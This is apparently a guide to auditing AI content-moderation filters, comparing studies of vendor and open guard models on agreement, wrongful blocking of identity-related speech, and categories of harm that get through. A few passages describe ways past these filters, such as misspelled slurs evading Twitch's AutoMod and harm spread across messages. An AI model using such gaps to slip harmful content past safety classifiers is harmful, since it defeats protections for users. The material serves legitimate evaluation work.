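|---|---|---|---|
| Gugg and colleagues | responses from five chatbots | kappa, yes/no | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | responses to harmful questions | kappa, yes/no | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Majumdar and colleagues | posts that Bluesky had moderated | AC1, eleven labels | 0.78 and 0.82 |
| Fasching and Lelkes | generated hateful sentences | average scores | 0.51 to 0.94 |

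The rows in this table can't be ranked by agreement because the last row contains no agreement figures and the others differ in content, labels and statistic.

The same two filters can get very different agreement scores on different samples. Suppose each has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and they make their errors independently.

| Share of items that are harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
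|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.89 |

When harm becomes rare, kappa drops sharply and AC1 rises, even though the filters haven't changed. The kappa of 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard comes from responses to harmful questions, so a news site shouldn't expect the same figure for its readers' comments. Comparing figures within a study is safer. For example, Llama Guard agreed better with WildGuard than with ShieldGemma on those responses, at the study's thresholds.

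### Nobody seems to have compared severity levels directly

No published study appears to test whether two vendors' severity levels agree. Researchers may discard Azure's levels to make its filter comparable with others. *Aetheria* (2025), which describes a moderation system made of several AI agents, used OpenAI's overall verdict and counted anything Azure rated level 2 or higher as harmful, so a personal insult and a bomb threat counted the same under the Azure rule.

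*Beyond the Flag* (2026) comes closer. It converts OpenAI's moderation scores into levels of suicide risk, from indicators through ideation and behaviour to an attempt, and compares them with the true levels. The weakest conversion was right or one level off for 82% of posts, compared with 91% for the best general-purpose model. This is a lenient measure, because a filter that always answered "behaviour" would be at most one level off for every post except those at the lowest level. The study also compares each method only with the true levels, not one vendor's levels with another's.

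A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Azure and Hive both grade severity for hate and violence, so a researcher could send the same messages to both and count how many at each Azure level received each Hive level. The researcher could then check whether the two rank messages in the same order of severity, which doesn't require deciding which Azure level matches Hive's level 2. Until somebody does this, anyone converting between vendors' levels has to rely on the written definitions and assume that the classifiers follow them.

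### Agreement is not accuracy

If two filters give different verdicts on an item that a policy clearly allows or forbids, one of them must be wrong under that policy. Filters that disagree on 8% of such items therefore have error rates that add up to at least 8%. Their actual error rates could be much higher, because both filters can be wrong about the items they agree on.

Filters share errors. *GrandGuard* (2026) tests five of them on unsafe prompts involving elderly people. OpenAI's moderation API caught 6% of the prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 38%. Even if they never caught the same prompt, at least 56% got past both, so the two filters agreed on those prompts and were both wrong.

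A majority vote doesn't solve this problem. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if at least two of their three guard models flagged it. When they read some of the responses themselves, they found accurate answers to harmful questions that the guard models hadn't flagged but probably should have. Many were about historical events or nonviolent crimes.

Filters can also agree on flags that people would reject. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students review 500 of their web sentences, and the students would have kept 91% of what the guard models flagged. This isn't an error rate, because the sample deliberately included many disputed sentences and the students were deciding what to remove from training data. But it is a good reason to have people also review random samples of what both filters flagged and what both passed, since reviewing only the disagreements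 would miss the errors that filters share.

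## Checking what is blocked by mistake

A filter can have a low false positive rate overall and still block most of the allowed messages about one subject or group, so over-blocking needs its own test. The largest audits found this problem in every filter they tested. Many filters react strongly to slurs and to words such as "gay" and "Muslim", so they block speech by or about people who are often targets of hate. But auditors also count as mistakes some content that the filter's rules deliberately cover, and those cases need a different fix.

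### Building the test

An over-blocking test consists of content that the policy allows but that resembles content it forbids. Five kinds are useful for most filters:

- counter-speech, which answers or condemns hateful statements and often quotes them
- reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves
- news and history about violence or hate
- health questions, including those about sex, drugs and self-harm
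- fiction with violence or crime.

At least two people should label each item under the company's current policy and note which sentence of the policy allows it. The labels that come with a public dataset aren't enough, because they follow someone else's policy. If the labellers still disagree after discussing an item, the policy is probably unclear, and the item shouldn't count as a filter error.

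Each allowed item also needs a forbidden counterpart with similar wording. For example, a report of a stabbing can be paired with a message praising it. Without these counterparts, a filter that blocks nothing would get a perfect score. The tester runs both sets through the filter and calculates a block rate for each kind of content at every threshold. The figures below are invented.

| Content | Block low and above | Block medium and above | Block only high |
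|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | 48% | 15% | 2% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 85% | 70% | 20% |
| News and history | 35% | 10% | 1% |
| Health questions | 25% | 8% | 1% |
| Fiction | 55% | 30% | 6% |
| Forbidden twins | 95% | 82% | 35% |

The middle threshold might be acceptable for news and health questions. No threshold works for reclaimed slurs, because the only one that allows most of them also allows two thirds of the forbidden content. A company with these results would need a different filter or a human reviewer for slurs.

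With 100 items of one kind, a block rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference between 20% for one group and 30% for another takes about 300 items per group. These rates will be much higher than the filter's error rate on ordinary traffic because the items are deliberately hard.

### Mistake or rule?

When the filter blocks an item that the company's policy allows, the tester should look up the vendor's definition of the category. If the definition doesn't cover the item, the classifier made a mistake. If it does, the vendor's rule is broader than the company's policy. For example, Azure rates a plea for help with thoughts of self-harm as low severity, which follows from its published definitions.

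If a filter blocks content the company wants to allow because its rule is too broad, the company has to raise the threshold, turn the category off or write an exception. A more accurate classifier would apply the same rule more consistently, so it could block even more of that content. If the classifier made a mistake, the company can report examples to the vendor or try another filter.

### Five commercial APIs in 2024

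*Lost in Moderation* tested five moderation APIs with more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four public datasets. Civil Comments has long reader comments, and HateXplain has short posts with explicit hate. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which expresses prejudice without slurs or open threats. ToxiGen is partly machine-written. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the API flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

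| API | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

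The researchers rate Amazon and OpenAI as the most consistent. But even the best API flagged 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint, because the accuracy printed beside it (70.3%) implies a rate of about 54%.

The table partly reflects the thresholds. For each API, the researchers picked the categories that best fitted the dataset and used the highest score among them. The main text gives a threshold, 0.5, only for an experiment on individual words. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one 83% of the time, but only 62% of its classifications were correct. A lower threshold would have caught much more hate but also wrongly blocked more harmless text.

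The audit's results are also a poor guide to what a customer can buy today. The audit lists OpenAI's model as text-moderation-001, but OpenAI released its current model in September 2024, just after the tests. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes Perspective API as deprecated. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft services it tested are different products from Bedrock Guardrails, the Gemini filters and Azure AI Content Safety. The audit is now more useful for showing what kinds of content to test.

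### How one word changes the score

*Lost in Moderation* swapped single words in about 35,000 sentences to isolate the effect of identity terms. It compared the score for "Being Jewish is fun", for example, with the score for "Being Christian is fun". Most minority terms raised the score, although terms for Latino people often lowered it. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, that increase is enough to block a sentence that would have scored 0.3 with "straight".

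They also used SHAP, a method that hides different words to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" pushed OpenAI's API towards flagging harmless text, while "lucky" and "health" pushed it towards missing harmful text. This fits the results on implicit hate, which often has no slur or group name for the filter to react to and may sound friendly.

Two of the researchers then read 928 of the wrongly flagged texts and recorded the likely reason for each error. The table shows some of these reasons as shares of each API's wrong flags.

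| Reason | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence naming a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Reader thought it was hateful | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |
| Reader was unsure | 10% | 13% | 17% | 9% | 11% |

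For OpenAI and Perspective, the last two rows make up almost a quarter of the supposed mistakes, so the actual false positive rates are probably somewhat lower than the reported ones. The sample contains only errors, and nobody counted how many reclaimed slurs each API let through, so the zeros for reclaimed slurs don't show that Google and Perspective handle them well.

Google's most extreme result may come from its choice of categories rather than from a mistake. ToxiGen has 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's API flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. But Google's 16 categories include topics such as religion, health and politics. If the highest score came from the religion category, the API correctly identified the sentences as being about religion, and a customer could avoid the problem by ignoring that category.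 The researchers were puzzled that swapping "Christian" for "Muslim" didn't raise Google's scores much. The religion category would explain this too, since both words are about religion.

### Nine identity groups

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured whether filters wrongly flag content about some groups more than others. The nine groups are men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight and LGBT people, and people with disabilities. For filters that return a yes/no flag, the measure is

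suppression = false positive rate for the group / overall false positive rate

A value of 2 means the filter wrongly flags content about the group twice as often as content in general. For filters that return scores, the researchers divided the group's median score on allowed content by the median for all allowed content.

Four of the study's seven datasets contain short comments and posts, about 544,000 in total. The other three (OpenAI's public test set, film plots and summaries of television episodes) contain about 24,000 longer texts in total. A plot counted as allowed if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, meaning it may be suitable for teenagers. The table shows the group with the highest value for each filter. "Claude" is Anthropic's general-purpose model with a published moderation prompt.

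| Filter | Short comments and posts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | non-Christian, 1.20 | non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective API | LGBT, 1.58 | men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI, flags | non-Christian, 2.19 | men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | white, 2.33 | non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude | white, 1.97 | men, 2.96 |

Perspective, which is being discontinued, did best. Each ratio is relative to the service's overall error rate, so a high ratio can still mean a modest number of errors. OpenAI wrongly flagged only 3% of the longer texts overall, so its ratio of 5.05 for those about men means it wrongly flagged about 15% of them. Claude had a lower ratio but wrongly flagged about 25% of them, because its overall rate was 8%. Claude's result on short texts can't be right as printed, since 1.97 times its overall rate of 60% is more than 100%.

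Action films probably explain why men have the worst results. In a sample of 50 OpenAI flags counted as wrong on the longer texts, 29 involved violence. OpenAI's violence category covers depictions of violence, so flagging a shooting in a PG-13 film can be correct under its definition. Of the 50 flags sampled from Llama Guard, 34 fitted none of the researchers' categories and the plots looked largely harmless, so those flags are more likely to be real mistakes.

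One of the seven datasets, Jigsaw Bias, puts different group names into the same short phrases, which separates the effect of the name from the effect of the plot. On these phrases, OpenAI's suppression value was 0 for men, 1.83 for straight terms and 3.59 for LGBT terms. Google's was 2.16 for both Christian and non-Christian terms, which supports the idea that its filter reacts to religion as a topic.

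The harm category also differed by group. Filters were more likely to flag content about disability as self-harm, content about sexual orientation as sexual, and content about non-Christian religions as hate. An over-blocking test should record the category of each flag, because turning off one category may fix most of the errors for one group and none for another.

Another way to measure bias gives nearly the opposite ranking of filters. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared how often four services flagged posts about different groups, whether or not the flags were correct. OpenAI had the widest gaps and Google the narrowest, whereas *Lost in Moderation* found OpenAI the least biased in its word swaps. The audits used different versions of OpenAI's model, which may explain part of this. Google also flagged a larger share of posts than the others did, which can narrow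 the gaps, since a filter that blocks every post has no gap between groups. A company should compare the rates of wrong flags for each group, and look at the rates themselves as well as the ratio between them.

### Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod, a tool on the live-streaming site Twitch, holds suspicious chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves them. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested it by sending more than 107,000 comments from four datasets to private test channels, with all four discrimination filters at their strictest setting. AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments and 16% of the harmless ones.

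The results varied a lot by dataset. In a dataset of implicit hate from Twitter, AutoMod missed 94% of the hateful tweets but flagged only 3% of the harmless ones. On DynaHate, which people wrote to fool hate classifiers, it flagged 41% of the hateful texts and 41% of the harmless ones, so its flags there didn't help distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones.

AutoMod relies heavily on slurs to detect hateful posts. The researchers took 110 hateful posts that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and it then caught every one. Small changes to the spelling of offensive words got most of the posts past it again.

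To test for over-blocking, the researchers chose 20 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o use them in educational or supportive sentences, such as one saying that LGBTQ people should live freely. Twitch's guidelines allow potentially offensive words when the supportive intent is clear, so most of the flags were mistakes under Twitch's policy. The table compares these results with the share of implicit hate that AutoMod caught at each setting.

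| Setting | Implicit hate caught | Supportive or educational sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.18% | not reported |
| Less | 5.31% | not reported |
| Some | 6.31% | 89.5% |
| More | 6.40% | not reported |
| Maximum | 6.42% | 98.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 89.5% as the highest figure, but that is the rate at the middle setting. Raising the setting to the maximum caught almost no more implicit hate and flagged nearly all the remaining harmless sentences. The maximum setting may catch more explicit hate, which this comparison doesn't cover. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary chat, because every test sentence contained a phrase chosen to be difficult.

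### Who bears the errors

The audits agree most about LGBT people and religious minorities, especially Jews and Muslims. These groups are also frequent targets of the hate that filters miss. If a filter blocks their replies to an insult but lets the insult through, they are worse off than with no filter.

Most of this research measures speech about a group, which can come from anyone. Chance and Chang come closer to measuring speech by its members. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur would be reclaimed or derogatory if the author belonged to the group. The models agreed poorly with the majority of these judges, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30, and agreed least on a slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

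WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although its developers built it for requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. ShieldGemma's hate policy names racial slurs, so some of its flags may follow that policy. No filter can reliably tell from the text alone whether an author belongs to the group a slur targets, and even the human judges often disagreed.

### What the remedies achieved

OpenAI trained its filter on template sentences that differ only in the group they name, so that the filter would stop treating a group's name as a sign of hate. This seems to have worked for most groups in the Jigsaw Bias phrases, but not for LGBT and straight terms. It also didn't fully carry over to ordinary text, where Proebsting and colleagues found that the filter still wrongly flagged content about non-Christian religions at about twice the overall rate.

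Adding definitions to the prompt had mixed results. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average score for a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A higher threshold might have had much the same effect, so a company should try that before attributing the improvement to the definition. Similar instructions made two general-purpose models, Llama 3 and WildChat, less accurate.

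A full written policy helps more with misses than with over-blocking. Shukla and colleagues gave seven general-purpose models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge a sample of the same comments. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful comments, compared with 24% for AutoMod. But based on their F1 scores, they also flagged an estimated 20% to 35% of the harmless comments, compared with about 17% for AutoMod.

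Checking results by group can reveal a problem but doesn't fix it. Achara and Chhabra found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed the gaps between groups in some cases and widened them in others. None of these audits tried a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds would be hard to use in practice, because the filter would first have to recognise which group a message is about.

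Human review is the most common recommendation, but none of the audits measured how many wrong blocks it corrects. Chance and Chang suggest sending people the cases that depend on who is speaking, but *Lost in Moderation* warns that reviewers may simply trust the filter. A company can check this by giving two groups of reviewers the same messages and showing only one group the filter's verdict. If that group upholds many more of the wrong blocks, reviewers should decide before they see the verdict.

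### When is over-blocking worth it?

Vendors can reasonably reply that some over-blocking is acceptable when the harm is grave. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems have endangered people and that companies may have good reasons to filter too much. The cost rule supports the vendors' reply in principle, since it sets a very low threshold for grave harms.

The reply needs evidence that the stricter setting catches more of the grave content. If AutoMod's results on implicit hate applied to a service with a million messages, 10,000 of them hateful, moving from the middle setting to the maximum would catch about 11 more hateful messages. Even if each miss were 50 times as bad as a wrong block, that would justify at most 550 more wrong blocks, or one in every 1,800 harmless messages. A vendor or customer who defends a strict setting should publish how many more harmful messages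 it catches and how many more harmless ones it blocks in each harm category.

The company also needs evidence about what its filter blocks by mistake, since some wrong blocks do much more damage than others. If the wrong blocks fall mainly on one group, the company should count that group's wrong blocks separately, because the people they harm may not be the ones who benefit from the extra safety.

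Finally, the reply applies only to categories with grave harms, such as chemical weapons. It does not justify blocking a sentence for containing the word "gay".

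## Checking which harms get through

A filter can miss a harmful message for at least four reasons, and a stricter threshold helps with only two of them. An auditor should therefore find out why a kind of harm gets through before changing any settings. In recent tests, many of the largest gaps were in harms outside the vendor's categories, such as fraud, and changing the threshold can't close those gaps.

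### Four reasons for a miss

| Reason | Test | Does a stricter threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| No category covers the harm | See whether obvious examples score any higher than harmless messages. | No |
| The severity definitions rank the harm below the threshold | See whether the filter returns the right category at a level the customer allows. | Yes, but it also blocks everything else at that level |
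| The model is unsure | See whether the scores are just below the threshold. | Usually, with more over-blocking |
| The harm appears only across several messages | Run the messages one at a time, then as a single conversation. | No |

A phishing email fits none of Azure's four main categories, so the filter may rate it 0 in all of them, even when the fraud is obvious. Azure does give advice on killing a stranger a medium rating, so whether the filter blocks it depends on the threshold. Setting the threshold to High lets the advice through, while setting it to Medium blocks the advice along with autopsy reports.

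The test for uncertainty requires a probability score, which Azure doesn't return. The last reason applies when, for example, a man sends "I saw you at the station" to the same woman every day for a month. If a filter checks each message separately, nothing in any single message would justify flagging it, and a threshold strict enough to catch these messages would also block a lot of ordinary conversation.

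The auditor also needs examples of harmful messages that the filter missed. On the service with a million messages, about 971,000 passed at the lower threshold and 1,000 of those were harmful, so a reviewer would have to read nearly a thousand messages, on average, to find one. It's faster to start with user complaints and a set of messages that people have already labelled as harmful.

### Eleven kinds of harm

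*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested filters on 1,400 prompts: 100 for each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless everyday requests. A second set has 1,300 prompts with chatbot responses and leaves out hate speech. The researchers tried to include only clear-cut cases. They ran 24 systems on the prompts and 23 on the responses, including guard models, commercial APIs and general-purpose models asked to act as filters. The table shows some of the results.

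| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial API | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
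| Azure AI Content Safety, one run | 52.9% | 1.7% | not reported | not reported |
| ShieldGemma, smallest version | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

Rates vary widely between categories. The next table breaks down OpenAI's results by category and compares them with the average for all 24 systems.

| Harm category | OpenAI, prompts | OpenAI, responses | All systems, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95% | 93% | 90% |
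| Harm to minors | 95% | 79% | 91% |
| Cyberattacks | 90% | 75% | 86% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 88% | 84% | 91% |
| Self-harm | 87% | 84% | 78% |
| Other illegal activities | 84% | 76% | 87% |
| Hate speech | 76% | not tested | 73% |
| Sexual content | 68% | 64% | 87% |
| Integrity and quality | 47% | 40% | 66% |
| Privacy | 46% | 72% | 76% |
| Harmful manipulation | 38% | 32% | 74% |

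Harmful manipulation includes scams, phishing and misinformation, and "integrity and quality" includes plagiarism, fake credentials and spam. OpenAI has no category for these or for privacy, although its illicit category probably covers some fraud. The lack of matching categories is therefore the most likely reason for its three lowest rates on prompts. Some of these misses may not matter to a particular customer. For example, a company that runs a writing tool might be willing to let plagiarism through.

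The same explanation fits Azure. It caught 7% of the prompts about cyberattacks, 13% of those about privacy, 21% about integrity and quality, 26% about manipulation and 29% about other illegal activities. Its overall rate implies that it caught about 81% of the prompts in the other six categories, most of which are closer to Azure's own categories.

OpenAI's 68% for sexual content can't be explained by a missing category, because sexual content is on its list. The next step would be to check how close the missed prompts' scores came to triggering a flag. Llama Guard 4 caught only 42% of the hateful prompts, although hate is on its list too. Most of those prompts were statements rather than requests, which may not suit a filter designed for conversations with chatbots.

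ShieldGemma probably misses harms because its threshold is too high as well as because its coverage is incomplete. Its smallest version caught 5% of the sexual responses, though it is meant to detect sexual content, and flagged none of the harmless responses. A lower threshold would probably catch more harmful responses, as the tests on Southeast Asian languages also suggested.

In loose mode, which counts controversial content as safe, Qwen3Guard caught 82.3% of the harmful prompts, 12.6 points fewer than in strict mode. Strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but those were easy to recognize as harmless, and strict mode does worse under a permissive policy.

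For some harms, it matters more whether the filter checks prompts or responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 53% of the self-harm prompts and 87% of the self-harm responses. For privacy, it caught 49% of the prompts and 96% of the responses. A question about self-harm can look like a plea for help, and a request for someone's address can have an innocent purpose, but the response shows what information the user would get. However, all the responses in this test were machine-written and complied with the request, so real ones may be harder to judge.

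### Confident mistakes

Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks and tested four guard models on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the one about everyday morality.

| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 17.8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 15.5 points |
| Aegis, from Nvidia | 16.7% | 18.7% | 7.6 points |
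| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% | 9.2 points |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 18.2% | 32.9% | 20.5 points |

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard flag so few harmless items that a customer could reasonably lower the threshold. Doing so would catch more harmful content only of the types their policies cover, and ShieldGemma's policy covers just four. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

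A model can have a low calibration error and still miss many harmful items. The general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 12.7 points, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its error was 6 points on harmless items and 31 points on harmful ones, because it was often confident that harmful content was safe.

A stricter threshold or a review band catches few confident misses. Hu measured the errors that would remain if people reviewed the half of the items each model was least sure about. On the other half, Gemma-2-9B's error rate was 8%, compared with 17% on all items. OLMo's was still 25%, compared with 32%, and most of its errors were misses.

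One statement that OLMo passed was that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It is a proposal to exclude a group of people, but it contains no slur, swear word or threat. The commercial APIs tested in 2024 also missed a lot of this kind of hate.

Gemma and Mistral-7B both flagged the statement, but Mistral's flag is weak evidence that it detected the harm. Mistral also flagged 61% of the harmless statements from the same benchmark, including one about the writer coming out to their parents. Gemma classified both statements correctly, although it flagged 33% of the harmless ones overall.

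A filter could also recognise the statement about disabled children as hateful and still let it through. Azure's definitions rate prejudiced opinions as low severity, and its default setting blocks only content rated medium or higher. A customer could correct this with a stricter setting, whereas OLMo would need better training or a replacement.

The order of the answer options can also cause general-purpose models to miss harms. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's miss rate on one benchmark fell from 33% to 9%, but its false positive rate rose from 5% to 31%. Gemma's miss rate there rose from 12% to 30%. A team that uses such a model as a filter should run its test in both orders before concluding that the model can't detect a harm.

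### Why no threshold finds stereotypes in images

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, checked three filters against human judgement: OpenAI's moderation API, ShieldGemma and Amazon Rekognition, an image analysis service. Eight people rated 1,500 AI-generated images for five harms, with at least four ratings per image. They considered how graphic each image was and whether it seemed meant to depict or promote the harm. The scale had four levels:

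- *safe*: nothing related to the harm
- *mild*: a connection that takes some interpretation to see
- *moderate*: clearly recognisable harmful content
- *extreme*: content so graphic that it is very likely to distress the viewer.

The study reports results for two thresholds on the human ratings. The main analysis counts images rated mild as unsafe, while the second counts them as safe. The filters' own threshold for flagging an image is a score of 0.5 in both.

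The table shows the results for OpenAI's filter. The last column is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often the filter gives a random unsafe image a higher score than a random safe one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Harm | Caught, if mild is unsafe | Caught, if mild is safe | Unsafe image scores higher, if mild is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 69% | 78% | 94% |
| Sexual content | 30% | 44% | 92% |
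| Self-harm | 15% | 20% | 95% |
| Stereotypes | 8% | 3% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 4% | 2% | 49% |

For violence, sexual content and self-harm, the filter caught a larger share of the unsafe images once mild ones no longer counted as unsafe, so it probably finds severe cases more easily. Similarly, most of the responses that BingoGuard's rivals missed were among the mildest.

The case for lowering the filter's score threshold is strongest for self-harm. The published rates imply that the filter caught only 14 of 94 self-harm images. But it scored an unsafe image above a safe one 95% of the time, and only one of its 15 flags was wrong. A customer who lowered the threshold would catch many more self-harm images but would also flag some safe ones.

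No threshold would work for stereotypes. The figure in the last column was between 45% and 49% for all three filters, whether or not mild images counted as unsafe. Unreliable labels can't be the main reason for this, because people agreed fairly well about which images contained stereotypes (Fleiss' kappa 0.62), although all eight raters had a Greek cultural background.

The lack of a stereotype category explains the filters' poor results on AI-generated images better than their training on mostly real images, which Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest as the cause. The training may contribute, but OpenAI's filter ranked violence well in the same images. OpenAI's filter and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes, so the researchers used the highest score from any category. OpenAI's hate categories don't work on images either, so the highest score would mostly reflect violence, sex or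 self-harm. A gory image with no stereotype in it would then outrank a demeaning caricature.

### Rules from banks, employers and schools

A filter that works well on a general benchmark may still miss most violations of a particular industry's rules. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields. They had language models write examples that break each rule and similar ones that comply with it, then tested 19 guards. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which sells a guard model, but the study didn't test that model. The table shows the share of violations that some of the guards caught.

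| Guard | Messaging platforms | Finance | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B, from IBM | 82% | 86% | 84% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 85% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 86% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 28% | 53% | 44% | 37% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 49% | 19% | 8% | 70% |
| OpenAI's current moderation model | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

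Llama Guard 3 caught 70% of violations in cybersecurity but under 8% in code generation. Its categories fit cybersecurity, which covers malware and phishing, much better than code generation, which includes insecure or biased code that a programmer could write without any bad intent.

Many of these rules are far from anything OpenAI or Microsoft offers to enforce, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that their classifiers work badly. But a bank can't rely on a general filter to enforce financial rules. Azure's 2% for cybersecurity is also consistent with its 7% for cyberattacks in the test by Waibl and colleagues, which used separately collected examples.

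A newer version of a guard may catch fewer violations. For rules based on the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations, Llama Guard 3 caught 25% and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%. On messaging platforms, the rate rose across the same three versions, from 36% to 49% to 55%.

### Harm spread over several messages

There is much less evidence about harm that builds up across a conversation. Kang and colleagues included conversations in which the user's intent gradually becomes clear, and found that guards did better on these than on single requests. This is encouraging only for filters that read the whole conversation rather than judging each message separately. Waibl and colleagues didn't test attacks that unfold over several messages.

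An auditor can run the same conversations through the filter in parts and in full. If the filter flags only the complete conversation, the customer should send it more context. If it flags neither version, the cause is probably a missing category or a weakness in the model. Some harms are spread across several conversations, as when fifty people each send the same person one mildly unpleasant message. To find those, a service has to track what each user receives.

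### Averages that hide grave harms

An overall detection rate depends on the mix of harms in the test. Suppose 80% of a service's harmful prompts involve scams and other manipulation, and 20% involve physical harm. At OpenAI's detection rates for those two categories, the filter would catch 49% of all harmful prompts. If the shares were reversed, the same filter would catch 84%.

A filter can miss every case of a rare harm and still have a high overall detection rate. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful messages, 50 of which concern the sexual exploitation of children. A filter that misses all 50 and catches 95% of the rest has an overall detection rate of 94.5%. A company should set a separate minimum detection rate for each grave harm and reject any filter that falls below it, even if the filter's overall rate is high.

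These minimums require far more test items than most benchmarks have. When a filter catches 95 of 100 items, its true detection rate could be from about 89% to 98%. Even if it misses none of the 100, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. A 3% miss rate might be acceptable for insults, but probably not for threats to kill.

### Fixed blocks outside the adjustable scale

Some vendors don't let customers choose a threshold for the gravest material. Google, for example, always blocks content that endangers children. A fixed block makes sense for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal in most countries and which almost no customer has a legitimate reason to let a chatbot produce. The cost rule would also put the threshold close to zero, and the children harmed have no say in the customer's settings. A fixed block also protects against mistakes, such as choosing High in the belief that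 it is the strictest setting.

A fixed block can still miss harmful content. When Waibl and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter, Google's own safeguards blocked about 42 of the 100 prompts about harm to minors and about 33 of the 100 responses. The model had to classify the rest. The test category is broader than sexual abuse, so Google may not have meant to block all of it, but a service for children clearly needs other protection.

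Customers can't easily measure how much a fixed block misses, since collecting real abuse material to test it would be a crime in most places. For ethical reasons, Waibl and colleagues did not write their own examples of harm to minors and used existing datasets and machine-generated text instead. Vendors that work with child protection agencies are better placed to run such tests and could publish the miss rates without releasing the material.

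Wrong blocks are also harder to fix when the customer can't change the setting. A filter used by a charity for abuse survivors may block the survivors' own accounts of the abuse. The vendor should give such customers a way to report wrong blocks and have a person review them.
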